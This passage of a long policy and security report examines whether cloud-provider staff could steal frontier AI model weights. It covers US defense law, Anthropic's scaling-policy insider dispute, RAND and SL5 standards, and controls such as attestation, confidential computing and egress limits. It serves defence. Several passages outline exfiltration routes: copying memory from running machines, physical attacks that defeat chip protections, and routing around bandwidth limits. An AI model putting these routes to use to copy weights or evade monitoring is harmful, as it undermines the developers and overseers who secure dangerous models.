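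The largest uncertainty is whether the ban covers engineers in China who edit code that Azure Government shares with Microsoft's worldwide cloud. "Indirect access" could include this work, but the phrase more naturally refers to entering a system than to changing a product. A broad reading would force Microsoft to trace every line of its cloud software to the country where it was written. Hegseth's August order that vendors end "any Chinese involvement" with the cloud comes closer to covering such work than the law does.

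GovWin IQ adds that the department must review its existing cloud contracts for violations. Congress also required the defense secretary to brief the congressional defense committees on the changes by June 1, 2026, and annually for three years after that. The briefings must cover the effectiveness of controls, any security incidents and recommendations for new laws. They could reveal what the February 2025 security plan did not if members ask where a provider's engineers are and how the provider knows.

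Other parts of the same act may make thorough review harder. Congress set mandatory timelines for the officials who authorize cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress also told the department to harmonize its cybersecurity rules by June 2026 and to eliminate requirements "unique to single contracts", Nextgov reported. Both changes address real complaints about slow and repetitive paperwork. But a reviewer with a deadline has less time to ask what "non-screened personnel" means, and an office that wants stricter staffing terms in its own contract may find them harder to justify.

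The ban covers only the Defense Department's cloud. After ProPublica's reporting, Microsoft suggested that it would also stop using engineers in China for civilian agencies, but Section 1692 does not require it to. Those agencies have to rely on their own rules and contracts.

### Section 1513 and AI model weights

Section 1692 protects a system because the Defense Department uses it. Section 1513 of the same act covers AI specifically, and it is the closest US law comes to a rule on how cloud providers must protect model weights. It requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the department's procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

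In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the protected technology includes a system's source code, training data and "numerical parameters (including model weights)". The requirements will apply to any company with a Defense Department contract or agreement under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology. They will therefore cover a cloud provider that only hosts a model for the department.

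The framework has to cover theft, tampering, supply chains, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress asked for the most capable systems to get the strictest protection. The top level would be similar to the protection of national security systems, the government's category for systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. If the department carried this out fully, a provider hosting a leading model for the department would have to meet a much higher standard than it does for ordinary business customers.

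However, the wording has gaps, including on provider staff. The list of topics includes insider threats, but only as a risk from "the workforce of the Department of Defense", which does not include the cloud provider's engineers. The department could still cover them, since the framework must address "all relevant aspects" of security as well as theft by anyone, but Congress did not explicitly require it to.

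The definition of a covered company leaves a second gap. An AI developer might sell the department access to a model that it runs on servers rented from a cloud provider. If the provider has a contract only with the developer, it may not clearly be a covered company, even though its staff maintain the machines that hold the weights. The department could close the gap by making developers pass the requirements on to their suppliers.

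Section 1513 also doesn't cover AI that the department never acquires. If a developer kept its most capable model for its own research, the section's requirements would not apply to that model's weights.

Congress also told the department to weigh the harm from slowing AI development against the security benefits, and to keep the requirements narrowly tailored to what each contractor does. These instructions give companies a good argument against expensive measures such as separate data centers or a fully cleared maintenance staff. They could also lead to sensible rules, because a company that stores one encrypted copy of a model doesn't need the same controls as one that runs it all day.

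Contractors have no new duty under Section 1513 until the department acts, so Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was premature in welcoming it for closing "a dangerous gap". Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a progress update to its defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, which the department does not have to publish. Briefing Papers warns that provisions that depend on new procurement rules can take two to four years or longer to take effect. The department took six years just to propose a rule for the 2018 law on source code disclosure.

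The timing of the next defense bill made it harder for Congress to press the point. The U.S. House of Representatives' and the Senate Armed Services Committee's versions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (both 2026) came out of committee on June 15, the day before the update was due. Unless the department delivered it early, the committees wrote their bills without it.

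Two other provisions may produce results sooner, though neither sets requirements for cloud providers in general. Section 1512 required the department to adopt a security policy by June 2026 that covers the AI it uses and includes protection against unauthorized access. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's client alert, notes that the agency will share this guidance with private companies and researchers. An AI developer could use the guidance as a list of demands when negotiating with a cloud provider, but the provider could refuse them.

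### The Justice Department's data rule

One federal rule on foreign access applies to private companies even if they have no government contract. The Justice Department's data-security rule, which restricts the flow of certain American data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, took effect on April 8, 2025, before ProPublica's reports, and is unrelated to digital escorts. The restrictions also cover people and entities with certain connections to those countries, including some companies partly owned by their residents, according to the legal commentary *New U.S. Regulations Impose Significant Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*. The department enforced the rule leniently for the first 90 days, through July 8, 2025, according to the law firm Koley Jessen's *New Federal Efforts Aim to Restrict Access to Sensitive Data by Countries of Concern*.

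The rule applies to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans, such as health, financial, genetic, biometric and precise location records, and to data related to the government, such as the locations of sensitive sites. Companies may not sell this data to the people and entities covered by the rule. A company may hire them or buy services from them only if the company meets specified security requirements.

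The Department of Justice's *Title 28* regulations use a far broader definition of access than the one Microsoft's arrangement depended on. Access can be logical or physical, and it includes the ability to read, copy, decrypt, edit, affect or "alter the state of" data, including through a cloud platform. A maintenance engineer in Shanghai with control over a server full of American medical records would probably have access under this definition, even without ever opening a file.

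The rule's list of protected data does not include model weights, which are not records about people. The rule therefore does not generally stop a cloud provider from letting an engineer in China maintain the servers that hold the weights. It could apply if a model had memorized personal records from its training data and could reproduce them in bulk.

Federal rules may protect an AI company's chat logs better than its model weights. If customers discuss their health or finances with a chatbot, the stored conversations could count as sensitive personal data once they cover enough Americans. The company might then be able to cite a federal rule when asking its cloud provider to keep engineers in China away from the logs, but it would have to negotiate the same protection for the weights.

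## Could provider staff copy a frontier model's weights?

Some provider staff probably could, if the machines running the model have no special protection. An engineer who controls the software that the customer's system runs on, or a team with enough time and physical access to the hardware, can try to copy the weights from memory while the model is running. No cloud provider employee is publicly known to have done this to a leading AI company. It is unclear how far AI developers have promised to prevent it, and in November 2025 that question led to a public dispute over Anthropic's security policy.

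### How the problem differs from the Pentagon case

The Defense Department can limit the damage after a leak. It can change a stolen password or reconfigure a firewall, and a spy who has read one file does not have the rest. An AI developer can't change weights that someone has already copied. A thief with one complete copy can run the model indefinitely and make more copies. The stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but it keeps any dangerous abilities it had.

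The thief also avoids safeguards that are separate from the weights. According to a security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. Anthropic gives only invited organizations access to Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability, while Fable 5 is generally available with more filters to block dangerous requests. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights from a server would therefore have Mythos 5 without the filters.

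A popular model also runs in many places. Suppose 50 data centers hold a copy and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. If one of the 50 has a 5% chance and the rest stay at 0.1%, the total rises to about 9.5%. The developer's security therefore depends heavily on its weakest provider. RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommended keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Both are hard for a company that sells its model through several clouds.

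The owners of those data centers may also be the developer's rivals. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all host Anthropic's models and all develop their own. Microsoft had no obvious use for the Defense Department's files, but an AI company could learn a lot from a competitor's weights. The tests the government applies to foreign engineers would not help here, because an American executive in Seattle who ordered a theft for commercial reasons could pass them all.

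### Habryka's argument

On the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its Claude models, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argued that the company was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for more capable models. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, while that version was in force. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), ASL-3 is meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft.

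Habryka's argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers, and its list of those attackers included corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many of their ordinary data centers. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions in which their customers can use Claude.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs, for example, or have a new copy of the model sent to a different machine.
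4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic had promised to resist an attack that it probably could not resist.

Habryka may have dismissed a weakness in the first premise too quickly. Anthropic excluded about ten "non-state actors with state-level resourcing or backing" that can develop new attacks using flaws unknown to the software's maker. Habryka replied that the theft he had in mind would not need such flaws, and that a list including Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to about ten. But the exclusion depends on what an organization can do, not on the method it uses in a particular attack. Google employs a team to find unknown flaws in other companies' software, so it would be odd to leave it off a list of the ten most capable private organizations.

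The second premise is probably right, and Anthropic did not dispute it. The third is plausible in terms of corporate authority, but an executive would need several people to cooperate and stay quiet. For the fourth, Habryka relied partly on the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends protections that he believed most data centers lacked. That is reasonable evidence about the industry, but it doesn't show which protections Anthropic's providers had installed.

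Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to the one at Volkswagen, a large company that cheated on emissions tests despite the consequences.

In an exchange on Twitter, he imagined a case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model. If stealing Claude's weights raised its chance of that by 10 percentage points, the expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would lose money on average if getting caught cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. Executives could also go to prison if the company were caught. Even on his favorable assumptions, the theft is a bad bet unless the company thinks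 it can blame someone else.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in a comment on the post. He wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment in which it deploys models, including clouds. He said the company had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named and had never said it would, and he agreed that it would have been in violation if it had. He added that "eventually, we will do so for ASL-4+". It is unclear whether he meant extending stricter protections to the clouds or making exceptions for them. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

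Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. He later reported that Clinton replied very briefly and partly off the record. On the record, Clinton said that a May 14, 2025 policy update, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concerns.

The two replies are compatible, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. Anthropic can apply the same protections in every data center without having designed them to stop the people who run those data centers.

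Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. His main concern at that stage was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that risk.

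### Are provider staff "sophisticated insiders"?

The policy, as Habryka quotes it, defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has "persistent access" to the systems that handle the weights or "can request time-limited access" to them. A basic insider has neither kind of access. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders.

Until May 2025, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then broadened it, writing in the change log reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the update "excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote. The company first put the standard into effect that same month.

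A provider's maintenance engineers fit the access part of the definition very well, since they can request just-in-time access to the servers that run the model. A support worker who can't log in to those servers would be a basic insider. Data-center technicians are harder to classify, because it isn't clear whether being able to open a machine's case counts as access to the system. An executive may have no login but can give orders to someone who has one.

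The word "insider" fits provider staff much less well. Anthropic's list of attackers included "internal employees", and the policy dealt with clouds separately, requiring the company to document how its models would meet the standard even in "a third-party partner's environment". Anthropic also justified the exclusion by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Habryka estimated that counting provider staff would increase the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. If that is roughly right, Anthropic's reason for the exclusion does not apply to provider staff.

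Karnofsky thought the broader meaning was natural. He cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition, which counts vendors and repair people with authorized access as insiders. He also argued that anyone with authorized access is hard to defend against, whoever employs them. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights.

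But Habryka was asking about people who can reach the machines, whether or not they are authorized to access the weights. Karnofsky later wrote that he had been thinking only of people with authorized access to the weights, and that even after asking around he did not know why the policy was worded differently. His narrower reading excludes fewer people, so Anthropic would have promised to resist executives and technicians without that authorization, and Habryka's complaint would apply again. Karnofsky guessed that these people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he was not confident.

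Habryka's reading of "insider" is better, but that isn't enough to prove a violation. Anthropic could rely on the exception for highly capable organizations, or on technical protections it has not described. Even so, a reader of the policy would reasonably have thought it covered espionage by any company, but at least two people at Anthropic understood it to exclude the companies best placed to attempt it.

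The company's reason for accepting this risk has also weakened. In 2025, it argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards, than from stolen weights. That argument made sense when the main worry was amateurs asking for help with biological weapons. It is less convincing for a model whose hacking ability is so valuable that its developer restricts who may use it.

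### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow unilaterally. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people.

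During the dispute, Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify the point about insiders. Anthropic instead dropped the disputed definition, and the version in effect since July 8, 2026 does not mention cloud providers' staff. The company plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. The officer could question a provider about its engineers, but the policy contains no specific requirement for the provider to meet.

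The industry recommendations go further. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It adds that this will probably require restricting employees and contractors, including the chief executive. These passages are about a developer's own staff, but they could reasonably extend to a provider's.

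Anthropic wrote that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. No such regime exists yet, so by the same reasoning a developer should still consider Google, Microsoft and Amazon possible threats, since they are rivals as well as cloud providers.

Anthropic gave more detail in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to ai.rud.is, the company still designs its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and still excludes sophisticated insiders. It also excludes states that use new chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop attackers of that kind.

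The developer expects the problem to get harder, partly because its weights will spread across providers with uneven security as it adds computing power. It also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as it makes its models harder to misuse or imitate through normal access.

Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including approval by two people for access, limits on how much data can leave the network, and hourly re-login for privileged cloud users. Most restrict people who gain access through Anthropic's own accounts and networks. A limit on outgoing data could also slow a provider's engineer, unless the provider controls the equipment that enforces it. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not reveal which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

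An incident in April 2026 shows that a supplier's workers may misuse what they can reach. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted for security reasons. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody accessed the weights. The contractors did not work for a cloud provider and could only send the models requests.

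### What other developers have published

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published safety frameworks, but by the end of 2025 neither company had said whether it counts a cloud provider's staff as insiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists general security controls, such as giving each person only the access they need and commissioning independent audits. OpenAI rents computers from several companies, including Microsoft, so it has much the same problem as Anthropic.

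Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, based on RAND's scale. Outside cloud providers are less of a concern for the company because its parent owns the data centers and employs many of the people who maintain them. Google can apply one set of personnel rules to everyone who handles its models, although it still relies on contractors and visiting repairers.

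Developers have a good reason not to publish details of their defenses, since attackers would read them. But a company wouldn't help a thief by stating whether its promises cover its provider's engineers, technicians and executives.

### RAND's Security Levels

RAND introduced its five Security Levels in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them as a reference. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a system is likely to stop. The examples in the last column, which are not from RAND, illustrate what that attacker might look like at a cloud provider.

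| Level | Strongest attacker the system should stop | Possible example at a provider |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A curious employee trying an unlocked door or a default password |
| SL2 | A skilled individual, or an untargeted professional attack | A hacker who finds an engineer's password in an old leak |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders | An engineer who decides to copy the weights and sell them |
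| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | An engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Several recruits, working with tampered hardware over a period of years |

A developer that claimed SL3 would therefore be claiming some protection against insiders. RAND gave "company employees" as its example of an insider threat at that level, and a participant in the Anthropic dispute searched the report and found that it discussed insiders almost entirely as employees. RAND's wording leaves much the same gap as Anthropic's did, because a developer could meet SL3 for its own staff and assume that the cloud provider had done the same for the provider's staff.

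In 2025, Anthropic excluded the insiders with the most access from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, which also put the standard below a full reading of SL3. For the most dangerous future models, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4.

### What the SL5 standard would demand of a host

The most detailed public rules for people who work near model weights come from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of the requirements for the highest security level. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Contributors include Jason Clinton and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, although the draft notes that contributing does not imply endorsement.

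The draft is voluntary, but a developer that adopted it would have to pass its requirements on to any company hosting the protected models, and that company would have to pass them on to its subcontractors. So a staffing company that supplied technicians could not apply weaker rules than the provider did.

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills out a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the employer also interviews employees and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth and fifth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth must also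 accept restrictions on work after they leave.

Any system with a network path to the protected weights has to be in a "Red Zone", built to standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The zone would have interlocking entry doors, intrusion alarms and shielding against radio emissions. It would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. The machines that hold the weights also need shielded racks, and each group of machines has to stay within one building.

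Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and fourth-level staff, needs a fifth-level escort throughout the visit, with a log of everything they do. Keeping two people in a zone around the clock would take 8.4 full-time workers, before allowing for leave. A provider with 50 zones staffed this way would need about 420 people who had passed the strictest screening, plus any extra escorts for visitors.

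These rules would prohibit the old form of Microsoft's digital escort model. The protected network has no connection to outside networks, so an engineer in another country could not watch a session over Microsoft Teams or send commands into it. An engineer who came to the site would need an escort with the highest level of trust, but the escort rule does not require the escort to understand the repair. That requirement would have to come from NIST's general maintenance standard, which left much open to dispute in Microsoft's case.

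Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private screening is good enough. A company can check public records and call references, but it can't consult intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has approached an applicant. They suggest developers may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new laws. Section 1513 could eventually provide a legal basis for stricter standards, but only for models the Defense Department acquires.

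The draft also fits poorly with how companies sell AI today. Its isolated network is meant for training models and using them internally, for example in automated AI research. A model that serves the public over the internet can't run on a network with no outside connections. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A provider would have to start on the buildings and hardware years earlier, and the copies that serve paying customers would still be in ordinary data centers under weaker rules.

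## Which technical controls limit what provider staff can do?

Cloud providers can limit their staff by requiring permission for each use of a privileged login, or by building servers that have no such login. Permission systems are common and work reasonably well against a nosy or careless employee, but they allow exceptions for emergencies and depend on the judgment of the people who grant permission. Servers without a privileged login, and chips that encrypt their memory, rely less on human judgment, though neither fully protects a model's weights from someone who can open the machine.

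### Permission to enter

Suppose a customer's virtual machine keeps failing and the customer asks Microsoft for help. According to Microsoft, the support engineer first tries standard tools and diagnostic records. If these aren't enough, the engineer requests just-in-time access, which a manager may have to approve. When the job requires direct access to customer data, the request also goes to the customer through a feature called Customer Lockbox. Someone at the customer gets an email, can look up the related support ticket, and approves or denies the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires.

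Google offers a similar feature called Access Approval. Customers have to turn either feature on.

Customer approval stops a support engineer who asks to open a customer's files without a good reason, but it does less to stop an engineer who can reach them without asking. Microsoft doesn't send a Lockbox approval request when someone working on the platform comes across customer data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to find a fault. An engineer who maintains the hypervisor also works on the platform, and might be able to reach a running model's weights without the developer getting a request.

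Emergencies are the other big exception. Microsoft can skip Lockbox during a major outage or a security incident. Google also lets engineers access data without the customer's approval during an outage, but only if they are on the list of people allowed to use that resource. Google normally records such access in a log the customer can read. Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases that don't appear in the log, including those where the law forbids Google from telling the customer.

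These exceptions suit most customers. A hospital whose records system fails at night wants it restored without waiting for someone to answer an email. But an AI developer that runs its model in many data centers might prefer to leave one offline until it has checked the request.

### A second person and a short list of commands

Google tries to prevent any one person from getting access without someone else's approval. For its most sensitive services, a colleague has to approve even emergency access. When Google temporarily adds an engineer to the group that controls a service, the membership typically lasts less than a day. An engineer who has permission still needs a way to run commands on the machine.

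Most of Google's staff can't open a command line on the servers that run its services. They use a program called a safe proxy, which carries out a fixed set of commands for them. An engineer can check a service's memory use alone, but a command that deletes files can require a colleague's approval. Some teams can't predict which commands they will need, so a colleague approves the unusual ones individually. In its 2015 escort patent, Microsoft ranked a similar method well above escorting for data security.

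Google's approver has much the same job as Microsoft's digital escorts, who often couldn't judge the commands they entered. The approver should judge requests better, as a colleague whom Google has authorized to check them. But a tired approver can let a bad request through, and a thief may get help just by asking a colleague for a favor, as Linwei Ding did with his badge.

An engineer who can't run a command directly could try to hide it in a software update. To prevent this, Google requires a second person to review the code, and its systems check that a program comes from reviewed code before they run it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check as a defense against insiders. (Borg is the system that assigns programs to Google's servers.) The check stops an engineer from running an unreviewed program next to a customer's data, but a reviewer could still miss a weakness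 hidden in an ordinary-looking change. Google also exempts some programs, such as early experiments that use no sensitive data.

Google makes one exception to its two-person rule. If a failure locks everyone out of the normal systems, one person can log in alone with keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Presumably very few people can get those keys, but anyone who does has the unsupervised access that Google's other rules are meant to prevent.

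### Recording the session

Google keeps a complete transcript of these emergency logins. It also uses software to scan engineers' commands for malicious behavior, but acknowledges that such detection is "inherently reactive" and that people can evade it.

Recording staff activity is a good deterrent for people who want to keep their jobs, such as an engineer tempted to read an acquaintance's messages. It is less effective against a thief who needs to succeed only once, unless someone acts on an alert before the thief finishes copying the data.

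### Keys that the customer holds

A provider normally encrypts stored data with keys that it manages. A customer can instead manage the keys itself or keep them outside the provider's systems. Google supports outside keys and can give the customer a reason each time its systems need a key to decrypt data, and the customer can refuse the request.

When files are encrypted with a customer's key, copies are useless without that key, even to an engineer who skips the approval process in an emergency. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, regards well-managed keys as the best protection against improper access by Microsoft's staff.

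The server still needs the key to load the model. Withdrawing the key later prevents a restart but doesn't remove the decrypted weights from a running machine. Before releasing the key, the developer therefore needs to know what software is on the machine and who else can control it.

### Servers without an operator login

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, tries to solve this problem by giving staff no way to log in to its servers. The servers use a design called the Nitro System, in which separate Amazon-made cards handle storage and networking, and a very small hypervisor divides up the processor and memory. AWS vice president Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that nobody at the company can log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff can only send a server a limited set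 of management commands, none of which can reach customer data. AWS says the design also covers machines with Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

If Nitro works as AWS describes, it protects weights much better than an approval system does, because an engineer can't get access by making up a convincing reason. Nitro also has no emergency procedure for bypassing security, so an engineer can't access a failing server to recover a customer's work.

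The outside evidence for Nitro is weaker than AWS's publicity suggests. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review seven claims about the system, including the claim that it has no login. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of NCC Group's report, found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims. They thought a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure, partly because AWS limits how many machines one person can affect in a given period. But they worked from AWS's documents and interviews with its engineers, and did no hands-on testing. Their review also excluded physical security and the inner workings of the hypervisor, firmware and Nitro cards. They therefore could not confirm that AWS had built the system as described. FedRAMP's reviewers have a similar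 problem when they work from a provider's security plan.

Redford and Kuan also gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chose to make them or was forced to. In Oliver Habryka's scenario, a cloud company's executives decide to steal a rival's weights. The lack of a login today wouldn't stop those executives from ordering a new version of the software with a way in, though many engineers would probably see the change, and one of them might refuse or report it.

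AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one part of Nitro. In June 2026, Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS had mathematically proved that the component separating virtual machines keeps each machine's data private while it starts, runs and shuts down. The component runs on servers with Graviton5, one of Amazon's own processors. Unlike tests, which check particular situations, proofs cover every situation that fits their assumptions. One assumption here is that the hardware works correctly, so the proofs don't apply to a server that a technician has altered. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

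### How a machine proves what it is running

A customer can check a machine's software from a distance before trusting it with a secret. This is called attestation. The details differ between products, but a typical version works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures.
2. As the protected software loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
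3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the fingerprint, so a dishonest operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
5. If both are right, the customer's key system sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the approved software can open it.

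An engineer who adds a program that copies the weights changes the fingerprint, and the key never arrives.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is secure. A machine running the approved version will pass the check even if that version has a flaw. The developer's own engineers usually write the approved version, so a dishonest engineer could add a backdoor to steal the weights.

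The customer also has to trust whoever vouches for the chip. AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its rented machines, including those with AI chips, in September 2025. Before that, customers could configure a machine to shut out their own administrators but couldn't verify that a particular machine had that configuration. Amazon designs, operates and vouches for the Nitro hardware. When a provider rents out a machine with protected processors from Intel or AMD, another company vouches for the chip. That separation is useful to a developer who worries about the provider's executives as well as its engineers.

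### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing combines attestation with memory encryption. It protects against people whom an approval system can miss, such as an engineer who controls the hypervisor. That engineer can still shut the model down, but copying its memory should yield only encrypted data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend this protection to the AI chips that hold a running model's weights. The chip can have its own protection, or the main processor's protected area can extend to a chip that has none. The two can overlap. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues found that they depend on the main processor's protected area to isolate memory and verify code. A weakness in the main processor could therefore expose weights on the AI chips.

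Google's AI chips did not yet support this protection, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter piece written after Anthropic's November 2025 deal with Microsoft. Anthropic uses Google's chips as well as Amazon's and NVIDIA's, so it can't rely on the same method everywhere.

Commercial use was also still developing in 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the systems that answer users' requests. Obstacles included the lack of a common attestation standard across different chips and the difficulty of investigating faults in memory that nobody can inspect. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI companies and could profit from their recommendations,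 but the obstacles they describe are plausible regardless of that interest.

Mantle is a newer Amazon system that runs AI models for cloud customers. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a system in which AWS operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. According to AWS, the parts that handle model weights also use signed attestation. Habryka doubted that most data centers had this kind of protection, though so far the only public description of Mantle's protection comes from the company itself.

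### What physical access can defeat

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protections of recent Intel and AMD processors. In some cases, such an attacker could also forge the attestation that customers rely on, including for machines with NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such attacks, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix.

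The manufacturers' position was consistent with their documentation, which had always excluded many physical attacks. But a customer who reads that confidential computing protects data from the cloud provider could easily assume that this includes physical attacks by the provider's own technicians. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that commercial products still excluded physical attacks. A complete fix probably requires new hardware.

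The protection still stops an engineer who works remotely, and a technician would need unusual skills and time alone with the right machine to defeat it. But if a model is valuable enough to attract a state intelligence service, the developer also has to protect the building and the rack.

Gekker and colleagues discuss a more ambitious control, a "secure weight module". This sealed device would store a model's weights and do all the model's calculations inside. It would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for reading out the weights. The weights would sit in a section of memory that the device could write only once, and fixed circuits would prevent them from mixing with the outgoing answers. If someone tried to open the case, the device would detect it and erase its secrets.

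Banks and cloud companies already keep encryption keys in similar sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, while a weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI chip. Its advantage over confidential computing is that it would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Even the best current systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

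Nobody can buy such a module yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing the casing alone would take 18 months to four years if it had to resist a leading state, and they think the complete device is several years from production. They suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. Even with a module in place, someone with only ordinary access could train an imitation on the model's answers. In Gekker and colleagues' survey of more than 20 experts, the module ranked eighth in importance among security priorities, while confidential computing ranked fourth.

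### Slowing the data on its way out

A thief who can read the weights still has to send them out over the network. Sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. Security staff who read an alert the next morning would be too late to stop the faster transfer, but they would have more than two weeks to stop the slower one.

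A limit this strict can work because text is small. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes, so 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 400 answers every second. Images and video take far more bandwidth. The limit doesn't have to slow the delivery of a new model to the data center, because that traffic goes the other way.

The 18.5-day figure is a best case for the defender. A thief who accepted some loss of quality could store each weight less precisely, and a copy a quarter of the size would take about 4.6 days. A busy data center might need ten such connections, and someone who could use all of them would finish the full copy in under two days. The limit also has to cover every route out, because an engineer who can first copy the weights to another machine in the provider's network could avoid the limit on the original machine's internet traffic.

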